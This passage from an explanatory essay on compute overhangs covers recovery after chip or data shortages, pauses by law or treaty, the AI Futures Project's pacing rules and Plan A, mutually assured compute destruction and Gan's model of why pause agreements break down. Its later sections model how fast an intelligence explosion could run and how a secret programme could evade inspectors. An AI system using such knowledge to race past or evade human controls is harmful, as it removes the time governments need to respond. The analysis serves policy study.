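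Lifting the controls would increase the number of laboratories at the world's frontier but probably not advance it. A 16-fold increase in compute is worth slightly less than a year of progress at the old rate, and it would bring Chinese laboratories level with companies that already have that much compute.

### How compute comes back

After a physical shortage, compute can return only as fast as people can build power plants, chip factories and data centres. Most large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. Chip factories in the United States took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add several more. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. A new factory also produces many faulty chips at first. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts,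 is due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Builders usually complete sites of this size in phases, so the compute arrives gradually.

Restarted factories may not match the old growth rate. If the stock of chips was tripling every year, two thirds of the chips at the start of the freeze came from the final year's production. Factories that restart at the same capacity add that number again in the first year, so the stock grows about 1.7-fold instead of threefold. To restore the old rate immediately, chipmakers would need to have expanded during the freeze or to convert factories that make other chips.

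Shortages of electricity and sites slow the growth of compute but don't stop it entirely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Developers who can't get more power can still replace old chips with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity, so there is less growth to make up afterwards.

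A legal cap can end much faster than a shortage, depending on what it forbids. If it stops factories from making chips, they have to restart, and compute recovers as slowly as after a shortage. But a government could limit the chips that each developer may own or use. Barnett describes enforcing such a limit with either a central chip register and location checks or a mechanism on the chip that counts operations and enforces a budget. Under such a limit, the chips would already exist, in other companies' data centres or running below capacity, and a government could remove the limit in a day. Developers would still need time to bring the chips together, but chips already linked in one data centre could start on a larger run within weeks.

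Suppose that when such a cap ends, a developer can use ten times as much compute in its next training run. Without any stored methods, that increase equals almost ten months of progress at the old rate. In the extreme case where every method found during a three-year freeze only works with more compute, effective compute rises 48-fold, equivalent to about 16 months of progress. Even then, the extra chips account for most of the jump, as they would after a pause in which factories kept delivering chips.

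## A data shortage: spare compute waiting for a method

One cause of a data shortage is a lack of text. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, and a developer gets the most from a larger training run by enlarging the model and its training text together. Once a laboratory has used nearly all the good text, a larger run mostly repeats the same material and gains less. The other cause is a missing training method. Predicting text may not teach some ability that developers want, such as learning a job over several months, and then more chips won't help until somebody finds another way to train.

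During the shortage, AI companies keep adding chips because customers pay to use existing models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. As long as revenue and investment hold up, the overhang grows each month until someone finds a method that can use the spare compute. That one discovery can then release the overhang without any change in the law or any new factory.

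### When the text runs out

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told NeurIPS, the biggest academic conference on machine learning, that pretraining was coming to an end because developers had run out of internet data. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, an interview from the same month, Lambert points out that Sutskever had said only that pretraining "as we know it" was ending, meaning the kind that developers could scale quickly on internet text.

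The date when text runs out depends little on how much of it exists. If training datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory that has used a tenth of the useful text will run out in two and a half years, and one that has used a hundredth will run out in five. Doubling the usable stock, whether by adding private archives or accepting lower-quality text, delays that date by about nine months.

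Developers can also have models write training data, known as synthetic data. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, in 2024 but did not release it. SemiAnalysis said Anthropic used it to generate data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade that model's answers, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Sonnet was much cheaper to run, and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output for it, against $75 for its previous large model. Nvidia and Microsoft also relied heavily on synthetic data for their released reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*.

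In Anthropic's case, a strong model taught a weaker one, which makes good models cheaper but doesn't advance the frontier. To get beyond its best model, a lab needs a way to tell good output from bad that doesn't depend on the model, such as a test that a program must pass or a known answer to a math problem. Synthetic data therefore helps most in programming and mathematics, and it may help much less where answers can't be checked automatically.

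### The later the software, the more hardware

The idea that a missing method stores up hardware is older than today's language models. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from an argument that several prominent AI researchers had made in some form:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades.
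2. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write software for broadly human-level AI within about two more decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to program it. In his summary of the talk he and Shulman gave, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg considers what follows if the critics are right. "Singularity" here means explosive growth in machine intelligence that might follow human-level AI.

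Shulman and Sandberg found some support for the critics. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger jumps. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, with no equally radical gain in machine intelligence. They suggested that serial bottlenecks, steps that people can only take one after another, slow AI progress. The necessary inventions are rare, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to see the result of one experiment before designing the next.

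Hardware improves whether or not the software is ready. If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a rich project can just afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and after that, growth can be only as fast as hardware improvement. If the software is hard to develop, hardware will pass the required level long before anyone can use it. Once the last piece of software is in place, the developer can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and smoothly.

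Their argument can be written as a formula:

copies at once = N × 2^(T/D)

N is the number of copies the developer could run if the software had arrived together with the hardware, T is the software's delay, and D is the hardware's doubling time. In the 2010 picture, N is close to 1, so a ten-year delay allows about 32 copies at the older pace of one doubling every two years. AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months, so a three-year delay multiplies the number of copies by about 35.

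N is no longer close to 1, because training a modern model takes far more chips than running it. For GPT-4, N was about 1,250, using the figures in the first section. The claim that an early arrival would be soft therefore looks doubtful. The claim that a late one would be sharp still holds, because a three-year delay would raise N to about 44,000 if the new system took as much compute to run as GPT-4.

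Sandberg thought an abrupt arrival would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and developers would have strong incentives to compromise on safety. He wondered whether institutions could prepare, perhaps even by deliberately slowing hardware improvement, but he doubted they would. He thought that after many years of disappointing progress, few people would bother to maintain protections against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely.

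### How much of the hardware is really spare

Chips that accumulate during a data shortage are rarely idle, because customers are using them. A much larger training run would tie them up for months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips this way.

That objection applies less to running many copies of a finished model. The copies don't need to be in one data centre, so they can run on the same scattered chips that served the old model the day before. If the new model does more valuable work, its developer has an obvious reason to switch.

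A new method also needs experiments before developers can scale it up. Sholto Douglas, who works on training at Anthropic, says a laboratory has to be sure the algorithm is right before it commits to a large run. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example of scaling up too soon. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to force a result with money. If Shulman and Sandberg are right that experiments leading to a discovery have to run one after another, those that follow it probably do too, which would slow the use of the stored chips.

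Their premise also weakens the argument that many copies would lead to an intelligence explosion. If 10,000 human researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, then 44,000 copies of a human-level AI may not improve AI much faster than a few thousand would. Copies that think faster would help more, but they would still have to wait for month-long training experiments to finish. The premise doesn't imply the same limit for work that splits easily into separate tasks, such as searching many programs for security flaws.

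Spare compute might also shorten the stall. Shulman and Sandberg say that better hardware helps researchers evolve new algorithms and use larger datasets, and in the previous section's models of algorithmic progress, discovery depends on compute for experiments. A laboratory with 35 times as many chips can try many more ideas at once. That helps a lot if parallel trials can find the missing method, but very little if progress depends on a single insight.

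### The slow period in pretraining

Between 2023 and 2025 developers largely stopped getting better models by pretraining bigger ones. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Late in 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

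In late 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements of the period. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, appeared on 22 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits based on the measure. *Perplexity* indicates how well a model predicts the next token of a text that it has not seen in training, and a lower score is better. Pachocki reports its logarithm:

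log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would score 0. The table below converts the scores into the typical probability a model gives the right token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in the field. Pachocki supplied all the scores except Microsoft's.

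| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the remaining points off OpenAI's graph. He found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better than the models on either side of it. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, and he calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. The total fall from GPT-4 to the model that solved the mathematical problems is 0.15, nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of that 0.15 came in 2026.

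Missing text was probably not the main cause of the slow period. Transformer gives two other causes: laboratories had found cheaper ways to improve their models than pretraining larger ones, and they didn't have enough chips. You calculates that making models a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems automating the research. His account includes no single discovery that put idle chips to use.

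The improvement is also evidence against the strongest reading of Sutskever's claim, that a shortage of text had ended pretraining gains for good. If that were true, OpenAI could hardly have lowered its loss (another name for log-perplexity) so far within a year, though the gains may be limited to the kind of text OpenAI tests.

### Doubts about the loss figures

That text is computer code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The recent scores could have a similar problem. If OpenAI had shifted its training mix towards code, this loss would have fallen faster than the loss on ordinary prose, and the 2026 improvement would overstate the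 general gain.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible. He adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set makes scores noisier. It also makes leaks more serious, because a few passages that resemble the training data can raise the overall score.

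The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the graph. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenisers produce systematic differences in perplexity. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new one cut the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, so the flat stretch might be partly an illusion. The steep fall after GPT-5.2 would remain, unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

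Microsoft's test of MAI-2 Base gives some independent support to the recent scores. On OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's tokeniser, the model scored close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This support doesn't extend to scores from before 2026. The best reason to believe in the flat stretch is that it agrees with other evidence, namely the reports about Orion, the reception of GPT-4.5 and the smaller training run for GPT-5.

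Even an accurate graph would not show how many years of progress a given fall in loss represents. Nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect predictor could reach on this code. Pachocki expects that as models approach that limit, ever smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

### Reasoning models and their spare compute

Developers found a different method before pretraining recovered. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on difficult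 science questions and competition mathematics, even though OpenAI didn't use much more compute to train it.

Reasoning training started out using a tiny share of the available chips. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining. The Decoder puts the reasoning phase of typical models in 2025 at between 10^23 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10^26. Developers could therefore scale up reasoning training 100 to 1,000 times before it used as much compute as the largest existing runs.

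This is close to what Shulman and Sandberg describe, because the method arrived after the hardware and had plenty of room to scale. Developers used up that room quickly, but not all at once. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that if reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to its successor o3, it would catch up with the total training compute of frontier models within perhaps a year. At four months per tenfold step, the gap would close in eight to twelve months. After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for no more than one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

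Each increase in compute also brought a smaller gain than its size suggests. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. If that relationship holds for smaller increases, using the spare factor of 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as letting the model think 10 to 30 times as long. Ord adds that such increases were possible only because developers started with very little reinforcement-learning compute, and that increases of this size will soon be impractical.

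### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The trouble in pretraining did not stop capability from rising, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier thus gained at least 20 points in 14 months, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

The rise was not steady, though. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The frontier didn't move on this measure during that year, which fits the definition of a scaling stall, but only because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals when it appeared. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. Jumps between leaders have been more frequent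 but smaller.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for a change of speed. For each, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later models. The best fit for three measures, including the index, was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Other curves that bend upwards fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

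The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while laboratories have been training models for different conditions. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

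A trend two to three times as steep is a large acceleration but well short of an abrupt resumption. Progress was therefore fast but fairly gradual in the best modern example of a method arriving when chips were available. Developers scaled the method up in steps and learned from each model, while customers kept using most of the chips. This example is only weak evidence about longer stalls, because little spare compute could accumulate. Chips were scarce for pretraining at the time, and laboratories found an alternative less than two years after the first signs of trouble.

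An average over many benchmarks can also hide a jump in a single ability. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to the one that scored about 0.76, which then solved one problem after another. Nobody had known beforehand what a model with that score would be able to do. Mowshowitz accepts this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the breakthrough, because everything else about the models was improving at the same time. If the lower loss did cause it, releasing a stored input could produce gradual gains on an index but a sudden gain in the ability that matters most.

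### Abilities that still lack data or a method

Reinforcement learning also has data problems. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives one reason AI systems have been so slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs and websites, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Models can't practise at scale on real sites and programs. A thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand copies that tried the same purchase. Developers can build imitations of common programs for practice, but this takes a lot of human labour.

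This kind of data shortage could last while revenue from coding keeps paying for more chips. Developers might end it gradually, one imitation program at a time, or quickly if AI systems learned to build the imitations themselves. If it ended gradually, each improvement would go into the next model, and little spare compute would accumulate.

Pachocki thinks AI could also supply missing methods for pretraining. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He considers an "avalanche" of fundamental advances conceivable as early as 2027. This would remove the serial bottleneck that Shulman and Sandberg's argument depends on, at a time when laboratories already have chips for very large training runs. How abruptly progress followed would then depend mainly on how many of the ideas worked without a long series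 of experiments.

Learning on the job may be another missing method. Today's models generally don't update their weights from the work they do for customers, so laboratories throw away what the podcast describes as their most valuable data. A developer that found a reliable way to use this data would already have the chips and a constant supply of tasks, and the chips could collect the experience while serving customers. Others think no such breakthrough will be needed. If models can hold months of work in their short-term memory, they could learn a job without changing their weights, and the ability would arrive gradually as that memory grows.

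## A pause by law or treaty while chips keep coming

During a pause, as in a data shortage, customers keep paying for existing models and chipmakers keep delivering chips. Unlike in a data shortage, developers already have a method that works, so they can plan a larger training run before the law or treaty ends.

### The case that pausing builds an overhang

A realistic ban would probably cover only the largest training runs. Chips and methods would keep improving, budgets would keep growing, and hobbyists would find ways to run language models faster on their own computers. If the ban ended overnight, all of these gains could go into a single training run. More companies might attempt such a run, because smaller firms would have had time to catch up while the ban held the leaders back.

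One forum commenter estimated the overhang from a three-year pause, starting from the fourfold improvement in running AI models between Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards. If Nvidia brings out three more generations with the same gain during the pause, a billion dollars will buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. The commenter adds another factor of 64 for better algorithms and a factor of 8 for budgets that double every year, for a combined factor of about 32,000.

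The multiplication is right, but the inputs are too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three years cover about one and a half generations, and a fourfold gain per generation would give an eightfold gain. Fourfold is plausible for running models, but new chips also cost more, and the calculation is about what the same money buys. By one estimate, the compute a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold in three years. The factor for algorithms is also too high, since a threefold yearly gain gives 27-fold in three years.

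| Gain over a three-year pause | Commenter's figures | One and a half chip generations | Compute per dollar up 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same money | 64 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 27 | 27 |
| Larger budgets | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 32,768 | 1,728 | about 590 |
| Years of progress at the old rate | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The last row uses the old rate from the treaty example, 15-fold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, the commenter's total equals almost four years of progress, so the three-year pause would leave AI further ahead than if nobody had paused. The argument contains no reason why a pause would do that.

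The corrected totals still recover most of the lost time, but they are upper limits. They assume that researchers find new methods at full speed without large runs, and that investors pay for a run eight times as expensive as the last one without seeing any model in between.

### Whether the delay matters more

A forum post drafted in August 2023 argues that a pause lowers demand for every input to AI progress, and also questions how much weight an overhang deserves. A pause's direct effect is delay, and an overhang is a side effect. Side effects are sometimes larger than direct ones, but the post puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims this about a particular rule.

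The delay helps most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause. Someone who thinks it is unlikely to arrive in the next three years would expect little benefit from a three-year pause.

If safety work is most useful in a final stretch of a couple of years, a pause takes away much of that stretch only if developers can use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the post treats as doubtful. Gan's catch-up formula, in which only chips pile up, gives an intermediate result, with a one-year pause at the start shortening the final stretch from 18 months to about 11.

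Most replies to the post concern demand for chips. Commenters pointed out that the few laboratories training frontier models had never been the only buyers, since Nvidia also sold to gamers. They also argued that money chipmakers had already committed would keep hardware research going for a few years, and that students would avoid the field only if they expected the pause to last, perhaps for five years or more. The post's writer asked whether Nvidia really plans without regard to what AI laboratories will buy, and whether those laboratories would keep raising their budgets through a ten-year pause.

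Both sides can be right about different pauses. Existing commitments and paying customers could keep chip production growing through a three-year cap on training runs with little slowdown. That growth is much less likely to last through a ten-year ban on capability research, because chipmakers would have time to change their plans. Another commenter guessed that a cap on the largest runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, whereas a thorough halt to AI research would leave only the better hardware.

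### What the rule freezes

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed about a week later. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its proposals for the United States contain four options:

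- Companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, and any chip they don't need for that stands idle.
- Companies must give at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- Companies may use an AI model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
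- Independent assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a limit, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The first option is a complete pause in frontier training, which the AI Futures Project sees as a stopgap. Chips would keep accumulating at the full rate. If the number kept tripling each year, as in 2025, companies would have 27 times as many after three years. Engineers could also keep making models more efficient to run. Companies might generate training data just before the rule took effect and save it for later.

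The second option stores up much less overhang because it limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, not the amount. Suppose a company would normally put half of its compute into this research, as in Gan's full-speed scenario, but the rule limits it to 5 per cent. If the rule ends, the company can multiply its research compute by ten, whether the rule lasted one year or ten. By Gan's square-root relationship, its research would speed up about 3.2 times. While the rule lasts, the company still uses some of its new chips to train stronger models, only more slowly.

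The project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute. The increase at the end would then be fivefold, and research would speed up 2.2 times. There is also a loophole in the customers' 70 per cent, because a company could hire an outside firm to produce training data with its models, or train on records of what customers did. The project would forbid both, but unless companies also had to delete the records, they could train on them once the rule ended.

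The nine-month rule doesn't limit training runs, so it leaves no chips idle. When it ends, researchers would get access to models nine months newer than the ones they had been using, which could be a very large step if those models were improving quickly. The project's modelling suggests that, compared with the limits on compute shares, this rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It has the most effect where AI systems speed up AI research the most.

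The risk limit's effect on the stock of unused inputs depends on how soon a company can show that its next step is safe. A company that can show this without delay may proceed and use its chips as they arrive, while one that spends two years looking for evidence accumulates chips as it would under a complete pause.

The table compares these rules with a cap on the size of training runs and a freeze on chip production, assuming each lasts three years. It uses threefold yearly growth for both chips and algorithms.

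| What the rule freezes | What keeps growing | What developers could use at once |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest training run | Chips and small-scale research | 27 times the chips, with methods up to 27 times as efficient |
| All capability research | Chips and the efficiency of running models | 27 times the chips |
| Capability research beyond 5 per cent of compute | Chips, and research at a slower pace | 10 times the research compute |
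| Use of models under nine months old for research | Chips, training and the models themselves | Research models nine months newer |
| Chip output | Research on existing chips | Methods that need larger runs, but few spare chips |

A rule could also restrict what researchers publish. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, one commenter objects that limits on giant data centres are not enough, because somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another answers that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Even if that share is right, one exceptional method might be enough to create the danger. A publication ban would leave fewer methods in circulation when a pause ended, but it would give an advantage to the governments and laboratories that knew the secret ones.

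The overhang also depends on how long a country can keep the rule without falling behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. An American pause could therefore last about a year, during which the stock of chips would triple. A pause that bound both countries could last years or decades and leave far more chips unused.

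### Plan A builds more chips on purpose

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which recommends a long international slowdown and is written as a scenario. In it the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, pause frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

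Before the full pause, the plan holds back improvements in algorithms and lets the compute stock grow. It allows some progress during the slowdown because stronger models can help with safety research. If that progress came from better algorithms, secret projects could copy them. Chips are easier to control because inspectors can find and count them. With plenty of compute, developers can also use designs that are safer but less efficient. For example, they could build large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in an internal code people can't follow.

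Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would take joint control of new chips, establish where all existing ones are and move all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Taking control of new chips is the easiest step because only a few companies can design AI chips.

The extra chips become dangerous if the agreement fails. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because compute that nobody is using to improve AI could fuel a very fast race once the agreement dissolves. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the project's own figures to calculate how fast. Compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore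 run about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the factor of five per tenfold step. Gan's square-root relationship gives a factor of 3.2 instead, so the explosion would run 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. A year's progress would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Neither calculation includes a minimum time for an experiment or a training run, so both overstate the speed at the high end. Even at the slower speeds, governments would have very little time to respond.

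Algorithms would pile up as well. Plan A lets companies study new algorithms if they publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a country breaking the agreement could start using every banned algorithm at once. More countries and companies would also own enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion, so any of them might be the first to break the rules.

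### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

To guard against this, the AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build its new data centres close to its rival, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the site before leaving. The project chose locations that a rival could easily attack because it thinks more distant sites would make a war over the data centres, or a decision to leave them standing, more likely.

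The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If China detected a violation, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, that the other could not threaten.

Forethought doubts that the safeguard would work when needed. Detection would have to be very fast, because a two-week intelligence explosion could be half over after one week. A country planning to cheat might also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before its rival struck. A third power would make the arrangement harder still, because the United States would have to rely on China to destroy any European data centres near China.

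The more serious doubt is whether leaders would go through with an attack on a rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone for fear of losing its own. But the agreement only works if a country is willing to lose its own compute to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

The damage would reach far beyond the AI industry. In the scenario, economic output still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A defector with intact chip factories and large numbers of robots could rebuild quickly, so the rival would have to destroy those too, and by then they would make up most of the economy. As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests reliable AI systems that would automatically bomb the data centres of a country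 that broke the treaty. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

The alternative is to freeze chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting that way because it is easier to change course later. If algorithms turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could allow more chips, whereas governments that began with chips would have to scrap valuable data centres to switch. In the discussion of Plan A, a Lightcone staff member who had worked on the scenario proposes something similar called "Plan A*". Heavy limits on the supply of compute would slow algorithms too, and by that person's estimate could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The drawback is that algorithms leak more easily than chips.

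### How likely a breakdown is

One of Plan A's designers estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down, or degrading significantly, within ten years. This is a judgement about a kind of agreement nobody has ever made. It also counts failures that would release only part of the stored compute.

If the risk of failure were the same every year, it would be about 7 per cent a year, which gives a 19 per cent chance of failure in the first three years and another 31 per cent in the next seven. In Plan A the stock of compute passes 100 times its 2030 level after about three years, so more than half of the risk would come after that point. The danger therefore depends as much on the timing of a failure as on its likelihood.

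A colleague at the project estimates that a well-run secret Chinese programme could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. By 2040 the stock of compute under Plan A would be about 10,000 times its 2030 level, so 0.5 per cent of it would be 50 times all the compute that existed when the agreement began. To keep a secret programme below a fixed size, inspectors would have to account for a larger share of the chips every year.

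The designer who compared the two dangers put the chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is about to, at about 20 per cent, but considers a breakdown the bigger danger and thinks people underrate it.

### Why growing compute strains an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines why an agreement to pause might fail even though both countries gain from it. Two countries pause when one is six months ahead. The follower can secretly resume work and catch up with the leader's frozen frontier. The time this takes is how long the leader has to notice and restart. It shrinks during the pause because the follower's compute keeps growing, even though the visible gap stays the same.

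Each country compares four outcomes. In Gan's example mutual restraint is worth C = 2.5, a successful secret advance T = 3.2, an open race R = 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the open race. If inspections catch cheats at a rate of m a month and the time available is w months, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) / (T − R) = 1.5 / 2.2

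Inspectors therefore need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. But more inspections cost more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's baseline cost, the inspections are affordable only while the follower's catch-up time, w, is at least 6.9 months. It starts at 12 months and falls below 6.9 in month 18.9. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for the inspections.

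The date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months, not every 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
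| Equal rivals, with a 12-month head start decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. They also don't apply directly to Plan A's five-year pause from 2035. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's example, but grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year after 2033 in the figures Forethought cites for Plan A. That slower growth would leave a country more time to answer a secret advance late in the pause. Still, in any pause with growing compute, an inspection regime that is good enough at the start may be too slow two years later. In Gan's example, inspectors who need ten months to find a violation are fast enough on the first day but too slow for a violation that starts in month 12, because the follower catches up in 8.6 months.

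### Four ways a pause can end

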